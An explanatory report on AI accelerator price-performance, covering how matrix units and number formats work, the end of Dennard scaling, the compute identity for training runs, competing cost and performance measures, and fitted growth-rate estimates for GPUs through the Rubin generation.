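# Forecasting AI accelerator price-performance through the 2030s

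## AI accelerators and the flat-spending question

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines such chips as fast and efficient at AI calculations but slow and inefficient at others. An accelerator's price-performance is its computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, and its performance per watt is its computing speed per watt of electricity it draws. Shrinking transistors used to improve both reliably, but each further shrink now improves them less and costs more. How large AI models can become will depend partly on how fast both measures improve through the 2030s, because larger models take more computation to make and companies' budgets cannot grow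 forever at the recent pace.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

### Inside a matrix multiplication

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, billions of numbers arranged in tables called matrices. To run one layer of the network, the chip multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls this operation a fundamental building block of neural networks. To compute each entry of the result, the chip multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adds up the products. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but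 moves only about 3n² numbers in and out of memory. With n = 1,000, that is two billion operations on three million numbers. Because each number fetched from memory is used hundreds of times, a chip designer can fill a large area with arithmetic units and still hope to keep them in use.

*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how data moves through Google's TPU chips. The weights and inputs start in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The TPU copies blocks of them into a much smaller on-chip memory, which can feed the arithmetic units about 22 times faster than HBM can. The blocks then enter the matrix unit, which on most TPUs is a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each cell holds one weight, multiplies it by the input passing through, adds the product to the running sum from the cell above, and passes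 the new sum down. The chip writes the results back to HBM block by block and copies in new blocks while the arithmetic continues.

Nvidia's chips have matrix units too, which provide most of their speed. According to Nvidia's *Matrix Multiply Accelerators*, an H100 does over 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its matrix units and roughly 200 trillion in its ordinary arithmetic units.

These are peak rates, and a chip can fall far short of them if the memory is too slow. In one of the textbook's exercises, a TPU v5e multiplies a batch of input vectors by a 16,384 × 4,096 matrix of one-byte weights. Loading the 67 million bytes of weights from HBM takes about 83 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a third of a microsecond per vector. With a single vector, the matrix unit is therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Keeping it fully occupied takes a batch of about 270 vectors,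 or 11 if the weights are already in on-chip memory.

Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so the chips also need links to one another. A TPU v5p reads its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about 2.5 terabytes a second but exchanges data with its neighbours at about 0.1 terabytes a second along each axis of the network, about 25 times slower. These links can connect up to 8,960 chips. Larger groups must also use an ordinary data-centre network, which is slower still. HBM is also the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks computing trends.

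### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest hold the significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 uses 16, and the formats go down to FP4, whose four bits can distinguish at most sixteen values. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise, but it also allows smaller arithmetic circuits and leaves less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Epoch AI puts the H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit ones.

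For forecasting, a price-performance figure means little unless it states the numerical precision. Part of the past improvement came from moving to shorter number formats. Each move gives a one-time gain, and there is little room to keep halving once formats reach four bits.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Chipmakers improve their manufacturing in generations that they call process nodes. The name once described something physical. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame give the old rhythm: every two or three years, the smallest features on a chip shrank by 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each transistor then took up half the area and twice as many fitted on the chip. Current names such as TSMC's N3 and N2 no longer measure any length. (TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips.)

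People usually state Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the original claim was about cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that packing more components onto a chip makes each one cheaper, because more of them share the cost of the silicon and the package, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. At any time, some number of components per chip therefore gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this forecast, having drawn a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. Ten years later he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and in that form it held for decades.

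Transistor density and cost per transistor used to improve together, but they don't have to. If a new node fits 1.5 times as many transistors on a wafer (the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips) and the processed wafer costs 1.5 times as much, the cost per transistor stays the same. The shrink itself then gives buyers no more FLOP/s per dollar, though the chip may still use less power.

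The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that reducing all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor leaves the heat per square millimetre unchanged. With a factor of 1.4, the capacitance falls 1.4-fold and the squared voltage twofold, so the switching energy falls 2.8-fold. The smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, and at that rate it uses half the power of the old one and takes up half the area. Under Dennard scaling, each node gave twice as many transistors, each of them faster, for no extra power.

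Operating voltage stopped falling with transistor size around 2007. Shape of Code (2026), a blog on software engineering data, attributes this to the difficulty of lowering the voltage below about one volt and to current leaking through the transistor's insulating layer once it was less than about seven atoms thick. At a fixed voltage, a shrink that doubles the number of transistors in a given area cuts the switching energy of each by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8, so heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of about 1.4 if the clock speed is unchanged. Processor clock speeds stopped rising that year, and designers had to look for performance in parallel arithmetic, which accelerators provide.

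### The compute identity

The total computation that goes into training a model is a product of four terms:

training compute = hardware spending × FLOP/s per dollar × running time × share of peak achieved

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of H100s at their launch price of $34,000. It gets about 29,000 chips, or 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each dollar. It runs them for 100 days, which is 8.6 million seconds, and achieves 40% of their peak speed. The product is about 10²⁶ FLOP. (Only the chips are in this price. Buildings, networking and electricity would come on top.)

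Because the terms multiply, their growth factors do too. If spending doubles over the next year, price-performance rises 1.4-fold, running time rises 1.2-fold and the share of peak stays constant, the next run will be 2 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 3.36 times as large. If spending and running time stay flat instead, it will be only 1.4 times as large. Over ten years, 3.36-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 180,000, and 1.4-fold annual growth to a factor of 29.

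Spending × FLOP/s per dollar equals the number of chips × FLOP/s per chip, so the identity can also be split by chips instead of dollars. Epoch AI found that for the largest models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the running time 1.53-fold. Because these growth rates multiply, each one's share of the total growth is best calculated from its logarithm. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* quotes the resulting split, which attributes 40% of the growth to more chips, about 27% to faster chips and about 33% to longer runs. The share of peak FLOP/s achieved seems to have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable estimates.

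### How fast frontier training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute, the number of operations used to train the largest models of a given year, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold). That is a doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, which is 1,600 times as much in five years, or 4.2-fold growth a year. The trend predates language models, as Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds has grown between four and five times a year since 2010.

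Most of this growth was bought. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has improved by about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product is 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth even though the periods differ. On the logarithmic accounting above, rising spending explains more than three quarters of the trend. (The cost of a run includes the time for which it ties up the hardware, so longer runs are inside the 3.5.)

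The most recent part of the trend is poorly documented. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough public estimate of training compute, and that existing estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of 30. Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest run in Epoch AI's published figures. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

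There are hints that actual runs are smaller. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the training that follows the main run. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's biggest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models, and guessed that a larger run due to start in January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a lot of their computation outside these runs, on experiments to find better training recipes. Fivefold growth a year describes 2020 to 2025 well, but it is uncertain whether it still holds, so a forecast that starts from it may start too high.

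### What is left if spending stops rising

Spending shows no sign of flattening yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But these companies are growing partly by using a larger share of the world's accelerators. Together with xAI, they used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Once they have most of it, their growth will depend on how fast the total grows. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the build-out would take "dramatic economic changes".

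Spending on AI accelerators cannot keep growing at its recent pace through the 2030s. The computing power of accelerators sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, which implies that spending grows roughly 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, annual spending of $1 trillion would reach about $100 trillion in nine years, nearly the current annual output of the world economy. Spending may level off or fall long before then.

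Longer training runs will not make up the difference. To have the best possible model on a fixed date, a developer must start a run of T years T years earlier, with the chips and algorithms available then. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year, the useful computation in the run is proportional to T ÷ gᵀ, which is largest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs have been lengthening 1.4-fold a year and should reach that length around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. The share of the chips' peak performance that a run achieves cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% today has at most a one-time gain of 2.5-fold left.

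That leaves FLOP/s per dollar as the only term that could keep growing year after year if inflation-adjusted annual spending on AI hardware stops rising. The flat-spending question is how much growth would remain in that case.

Forecasters disagree about the answer partly because they trust different kinds of evidence. Some extend the trend. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year to 2030, given communication delays and the available power, chips and data. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible, but did not assess whether anyone would pay for it. The projected run would use 5,000 times as much compute as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but only about 200 times the power, because Epoch assumed a 24-fold saving, with fourfold from more efficient chips, twofold from switching to 8-bit numbers and threefold from longer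 runs. Extending the trend gets harder after 2030 because only the fourfold saving from chips could plausibly repeat in the following decade.

Others expect improvement to slow because transistor voltage has barely moved since Dennard scaling ended, number formats are nearly as short as they can get, and new factories cost more with each node. A third view is that the past trend belongs to one kind of chip, and that new designs, such as chips that compute inside their memory or with light, could restart it. AI systems doing the research could also, on this view, find improvements faster than human engineers have. Small differences between the disputed yearly rates become large over a decade. Annual improvement of 1.2-fold gives about 6 times as much computation per dollar, while 1.5-fold gives about 58 times.

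## Choosing a measure of performance and of cost

The choice of performance and cost measures can greatly change the calculated growth rate of price-performance. According to specification sheets, Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered full production in 2026, is 4 times as fast as the 2022 H100 by one measure and 25 times as fast by another.

### Which operations to count

A specification sheet gives peak performance, which assumes that every matrix unit is busy on every clock cycle. *Model FLOPs utilization*, a glossary entry by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that this never happens when a chip serves users, because the chip also waits for memory, for other chips and for incomplete batches. Delivered performance is peak performance times the share of it that a workload achieves. If peak performance per dollar grows 1.42-fold a year and the share achieved grows 1.1-fold,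 delivered performance per dollar grows 1.56-fold. The compute identity already has a term for the share achieved, so a forecaster who puts delivered performance into it counts gains in that share twice.

The choice of precision matters more. Nvidia lists Rubin's peak 16-bit performance as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, four times the H100's. The ratio is 17.5 if each chip uses its shortest format, which is 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for Rubin. Part of that larger ratio is a one-time gain from halving the number of bits.

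Total Processing Performance (TPP) puts all number formats on one scale by multiplying operations per second by the bit width of the numbers. Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a new mode lets it do 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. Both modes give 16,000 trillion, so the new mode does not raise the chip's TPP. Rubin's two shortest formats fit this pattern. It does 17,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, and both give a TPP of 140,000 trillion.

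TPP does rise when halving the bits more than doubles the speed. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is lower in the 16-bit format, at 64 × 10¹⁵. In its best format, Rubin has 8.75 times the TPP of an H100, but a developer who trains in 16 bits gets only a fourfold gain.

Chipmakers also quote sparse rates, which assume that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. Rubin's headline figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a sparse rate, and its dense rate in the same format is 35 × 10¹⁵. Comparing the new chip's sparse rate with an old chip's dense rate adds about 9% a year to the apparent growth over four years.

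| Measure (10¹⁵ per second) | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.41-fold |
| TPP, best format | 16 | 140 | 8.75 | 1.72-fold |
| Shortest format, dense | 2 | 35 | 17.5 | 2.05-fold |
| Shortest format, sparse for Rubin only | 2 | 50 | 25 | 2.24-fold |

These are growth rates per chip. Newer chips also cost more, so growth per dollar is slower on every line.

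### Which costs to count

The narrowest measure of cost is the price of the accelerator alone. The widest, often called "all-in", adds the rest of the server, the network, the building, and the power and cooling equipment. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) uses all-in costs. A training system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion, or about $45,000 for each chip of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Its successor, the GB200, comes in racks of 72 that cost about $4 million, or about $55,000 for each chip of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the same precision.

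A dollar therefore bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s with the H100 and 4.5 × 10¹⁰ with the GB200, a ratio of about 2.02. Nesov dates the systems two years apart, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.42 per year, the square root of that ratio.

Using chip prices alone gives almost the same result here. By Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which use TPP and constant dollars, a GB200 bought in early 2025 gave 2.16 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought in early 2023. That is a factor of 1.47 a year, or about 1.43 without the inflation adjustment.

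The two measures can diverge, though, because a cut in the chip's price leaves the other costs unchanged. A comment under Nesov's post breaks an all-in cost of about $49,000 per H100 into $33,800 for the server, roughly $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for the site. The chip itself cost about $30,000 in 2023. If Nvidia had halved that price, performance per dollar of chip would have doubled, but the all-in cost would have fallen only from $49,000 to $34,000, raising performance per all-in dollar 1.44-fold. Making the chip twice as fast at the same price would have doubled both measures, as long as the faster chip needed no more power or networking. So a forecast based on chip prices will overstate how much more performance a data-centre budget can buy when chips get cheaper, including when sellers cut their margins.

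Cost also depends on who is paying. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. If Google's share of spending grows, the industry's average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip improves.

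Purchase price leaves out the cost of running the hardware. Rental prices include it, but they also include the cloud company's profit and rise when chips are scarce, so they can change for reasons unrelated to technology. Lifetime cost, or total cost of ownership, is the purchase price plus electricity, hosting and other operating costs. Operating costs can determine which chip is cheaper overall. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found one model and speed at which output from AMD's chips would cost more than output from Nvidia's even if AMD gave its chips away.

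Lifetime cost matters more over long periods because the component that improves slowest makes up a growing share of the total. Suppose electricity is initially 20% of lifetime cost, hardware price-performance improves 1.42-fold a year, and performance per watt improves 1.2-fold a year. After ten years, a dollar spent on hardware buys 33 times as much computation, but a dollar of lifetime cost buys only 18 times as much, and electricity makes up more than half of the total.

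Adjusting for inflation raises the measured growth in price-performance, because restating old prices in today's dollars makes older chips look more expensive and the improvement since then look larger. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year since 2023 is in constant dollars, and the nominal figure is 45%. Over a decade, those rates compound to 54-fold and 41-fold improvements. The constant-dollar rate is the right one for the flat-spending question.

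### Why inference needs other measures

Inference is the use of a model after training. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. When there are few users, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, as in the TPU v5e exercise. FLOP/s measures only computing speed, but *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) models inference speed as also depending on memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronise.

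Serving more users at once makes better use of the chip but slows down each user's answer. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) compares the choice to one between a bus and a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own but carry very different numbers of passengers. According to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a rack of Rubin chips in a November 2026 benchmark produced 48,929 tokens a second while serving 1,536 requests at once, or 32 for each user. With five requests it produced 804, or 161 for each user. If both runs used the same amount of hardware, a token cost 61 times as much in the second. A cost per token is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the workload and the speed each user gets.

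*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could serve. The workload is agentic, meaning a model works through many steps and uses tools such as a code editor or a search engine. The unit is the capacity of one GB300, Nvidia's improved version of the GB200.

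According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 on the index, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. GB300s in racks of 72 also score 1.9 times as high as the nearly identical B300s in groups of eight. A measure of the chip alone would miss this difference, because both use the same generation of silicon. Epoch AI's prices imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. The gain per dollar is therefore about 1.5-fold in 8-bit FLOP/s, 2.3-fold in TPP and 15-fold in modelled inference.

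Li combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the effect of buying more chips, so neither measures the growth of price-performance. Their ratio shows that each unit of 8-bit compute could do about 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier.

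A fixed workload allows a fair comparison between chips, but the date of the workload affects the result. Models have grown, and some are now a poor match for the H100's memory. Quilici and colleagues report that H100-generation chips run Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, poorly, partly because of its size and partly because few engineers still tune software for them. An index built around the smaller models of 2022 would probably show a smaller gain. The 25-fold figure is best read as the gain on today's workloads, which is what a company choosing chips today needs to know. It probably overstates how fast hardware improved on the workloads people were running during the period.

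### Testing Nvidia's tenfold claim

On 21 July 2026 Nvidia claimed that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, delivers up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack, at a tenth of the cost per token. According to the small print on its product page, the comparison uses the Kimi-K2-Thinking model, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request. The baseline is the GB200, although the faster GB300 was already on sale. Nvidia says the cost saving applies to "highly interactive" use, but doesn't state the speed per user or the software version.

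Raw hardware speed explains only part of a tenfold gain. The older rack's chips are close relatives of the B200, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists at 9 × 10¹⁵ dense 4-bit FLOP/s and 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Rubin has 3.9 times the arithmetic speed and 2.4 times the bandwidth, and it draws at least as much power. The rest of the gain has to come from networking, software and the choice of operating point. The operating point can matter a great deal because the older rack can serve few requests at a time at high speeds per user, which makes the ratio between the two racks much larger.

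Software improvements also keep raising the baseline performance of existing chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same B200 chips. If the GB200 gained as much on Nvidia's test while Rubin gained nothing, a tenfold advantage for Rubin would shrink to 3.3-fold. Rubin's software will improve too, so the advantage could also grow.

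A test by CoreWeave, a cloud company that worked closely with Nvidia on the new rack, gives some support to the claim about electricity. CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on both generations and got ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt from the new one. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*, says the gain holds across the whole range of trade-offs between total output and speed per user. If so, Nvidia did not simply pick a favourable point. CoreWeave's result does not test the claim about cost.

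A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported Nvidia's own measurements of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower token costs, this time against the GB300. The workload was AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of a coding agent and is part of SemiAnalysis' open benchmark InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. In the AgentX runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, so memory for long inputs matters far more than in the July test. The multiple tripled even though the baseline was stronger, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on the workload and should not be used to calculate a growth rate.

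InferenceX is a better source for a forecast because SemiAnalysis keeps re-running it on old and new chips as the software changes and divides the results by total cost of ownership. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 running the Qwen3.5 model with 4-bit numbers gave 12 times as much output per dollar as an H100. Even this figure combines the effects of better hardware, lower-precision numbers, and software tuned for the newer chip.

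The prices users pay for AI reflect hardware price-performance even less directly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms and market forces account for part of that decline.

### Matching the measure to the forecast

The most suitable measure for training compute is peak dense FLOP/s at the precision developers train in, per constant dollar of all-in cost. The share of peak achieved in training is kept as a separate term. Total processing performance (TPP) is a reasonable substitute for tracking a mixture of chips over time, since it removes most of the one-time gain from lower-precision number formats, but it has to be converted back into operations at a stated precision before it can be used to predict a training run.

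Using an inference measure for training would greatly overstate growth. Nvidia claims a tenfold gain in inference between two racks, but projects only a fourfold gain in training for the same pair, with a quarter as many Rubin chips needed to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month. The training gain is close to the 3.9-fold increase in peak 4-bit speed, whereas Rubin's peak 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times the GB200's.

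For inference, the better measure is lifetime cost per token, or output per megawatt where electricity is the limit, with the model, the workload and the speed per user held fixed. Isolating the hardware's contribution requires running the old and new chips with current software tuned equally well for both. Few published comparisons meet that condition, so hardware growth rates for inference are much less certain than those for peak FLOP/s.

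## Measuring past growth and finding its causes

Most published estimates of past growth in accelerator price-performance lie between 25% and 50% a year. The studies use nearly the same statistical method, so their estimates differ mainly because they cover different chips, number formats and years.

### Fitting a trend

Anything that grows by a constant percentage traces a curve that gets steeper and steeper, but its logarithm traces a straight line. To measure the growth, an analyst takes the logarithm of performance per dollar, plots it against time, and finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. With Y for performance per dollar and t for time in years, the line is

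ln Y = a + βt

and its slope β gives the growth rate and the doubling time:

annual growth rate = e^β − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ β

For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's 2026 study of 24 accelerators divided the combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of all the chips sold by the constant dollars buyers spent on them. This weights each chip by its share of spending. A line fitted to the natural logarithms of the twelve quarterly figures rises by 0.399 a year, so price-performance grew 49% a year (e^0.399 = 1.49) and doubled every 1.7 years (0.693 ÷ 0.399).

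To estimate how much the slope could vary by chance, Epoch AI drew many random samples from the data, fitted a line to each and measured the spread of the slopes, a method called bootstrap resampling. The resulting 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply the computation a dollar buys by 22 and the higher rate by 159.

### Estimates of growth per dollar

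In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a line to data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used improved faster, at 40% a year, while the best-value GPU of each month improved by 26% a year. Epoch AI suspected that the 40% rate came partly from laboratories choosing better chips, and it considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years more reliable.

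In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied only the chips that dominate AI work. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre models from 2007 to 2025, but left about a third out of the per-dollar analysis because they had no price for them. For the rest, FLOP/s per dollar grew 40.8% a year at 16-bit precision and 31.3% at 32-bit. These rates use nominal launch prices. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year over the period, so the 16-bit rate in constant dollars is about 44%.

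Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year. At these rates, a dollar buys 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic after ten years but only twice as much bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made chips' memory much faster from 2016 on, but it also made the chips more expensive, which cancelled most of the gain per dollar.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 16-bit growth per dollar, 30% a year, differs from Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate by 11 percentage points. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons. Epoch AI's dataset covered some 170 devices, many of them little used for AI, and it tracked matrix units and ordinary arithmetic units as separate series. Using separate series, Rahman (2024) found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed per chip grew 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues use matrix-unit speed for every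 chip that has those units, and get 62%.

The switch adds a large jump to the trend. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and no matrix units before 2017, and the two additions together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A tenfold gain over 18 years averages a factor of 1.14 a year. Without it, performance per dollar would have grown closer to 24% a year than 41%. Buyers did get that gain, so it belongs in a history of price-performance, but forecasts shouldn't extrapolate it, because Nvidia cannot introduce matrix units a second time.

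The 49% in the 2026 study has a similar problem. The GB300 is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, which raises its TPP. By the end of 2025, the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending in the sample. Using its 8-bit rate instead lowers estimated growth over the same twelve quarters to about 40% a year.

### Growth per watt

Performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar in Nvidia's data-centre line. Del Sozzo and colleagues also tracked the fastest GPU of each year. The 16-bit speed of these GPUs rose 68.7% a year, their price 22.7% and their rated power 8.6%, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 37% a year (1.687 ÷ 1.227 = 1.37) and speed per watt about 55% (1.687 ÷ 1.086 = 1.55). Memory bandwidth per watt grew 19% a year.

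Part of the reason is that a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The newest accelerators use special power supplies and exceed that limit, so power may rise faster than it did in the sample.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found instead that price-performance improved faster than energy efficiency. Among machine-learning GPUs, FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years and FLOP/s per watt every 3.0 years. The paper used a broader sample and treated matrix units differently, so it is not certain that efficiency generally improves faster than price-performance.

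| Chips and years | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 33% |
| Machine-learning GPUs, 2023 study | FLOP per dollar | 39% |
| Machine-learning GPUs, 2023 study | FLOP/s per watt | 26% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s per nominal dollar | 41% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Memory bandwidth per nominal dollar | 8% |
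| Fastest Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | 55% |
| 24 accelerators weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | TPP per constant dollar | 49% |

### Why three years are weak evidence

In Epoch AI's 2026 data, price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year, so no period shows steady growth of 49%. A line through the first six quarters gives growth of 7% a year and a line through the last six gives 97%, both outside the published interval of 36% to 66%.

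The change came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, the GB200 and GB300, which went from nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% of spending at the end of 2025. The quarterly average rose as they displaced the H100. Once they had mostly replaced it, growth slowed again, to only about 2% in the last quarter of the series.

The twelve quarters record a single replacement of one generation by the next, so they are not twelve independent pieces of evidence. The fitted rate depends heavily on where in that replacement the data start and stop. The confidence interval measures the scatter of the quarters around the fitted line. It cannot account for the possibility that later generations will improve by less than Blackwell did, because the sample contains no other generation change of that size.

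A longer comparison in the same study partly supports the figure. In constant dollars, a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the TPP. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which is also a gain of 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 came out a year before Nvidia's first matrix units, so this comparison includes the full one-time gain from adding them.

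The longer records, which show price-performance growing around 30–45% a year, are the better starting point for forecasting the 2030s, but they still need a correction for gains that cannot recur.

### Whether Rubin lies on the trend

Rubin was not used in the fit, so it can serve as a test. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that each Rubin package contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon) made on TSMC's N3P process. Together they hold 336 billion transistors, 62% more than a GB300. The package has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. Shipments began in August 2026, just under two years after the first GB200s. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, it should have risen 2.0- to 2.2-fold in that time.

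Analysts disagree about the price of a Rubin rack. Bank of America estimates that a rack of 72 Rubins sells for $6 million and a Blackwell rack for $3 million, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*. The research firm Bernstein puts the Rubin rack at $9.1 million, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Part of the difference comes from their assumptions about memory prices. Bank of America assumes that HBM4 costs $18.40 a gigabyte, whereas Bernstein expects it to cost about $53 by the time Rubin ships in volume in 2027, up from $16.60 in mid-2026.

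Bernstein prices a Rubin GPU at about $55,000 and lists its HBM separately. With the memory included, the chip costs about $60,000 at mid-2026 memory prices and $70,000 at those expected for 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply about $37,000 for a GB200. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 with 16-bit numbers and 3.5 times as fast with 8-bit ones, which gives the following gains per dollar. (The $4 million for a GB200 rack is Nesov's figure.)

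| Prices compared, GB200 to Rubin | Gain per dollar, 16-bit | Gain per dollar, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, $37,000 to $60,000 | 1.0-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Chip, $37,000 to $70,000 | 0.85-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Rack, $3 million to $6 million | 0.8-fold | 1.75-fold |
| Rack, $4 million to $9.1 million | 0.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Trend of 49% a year | 2.0- to 2.2-fold | 2.0- to 2.2-fold |

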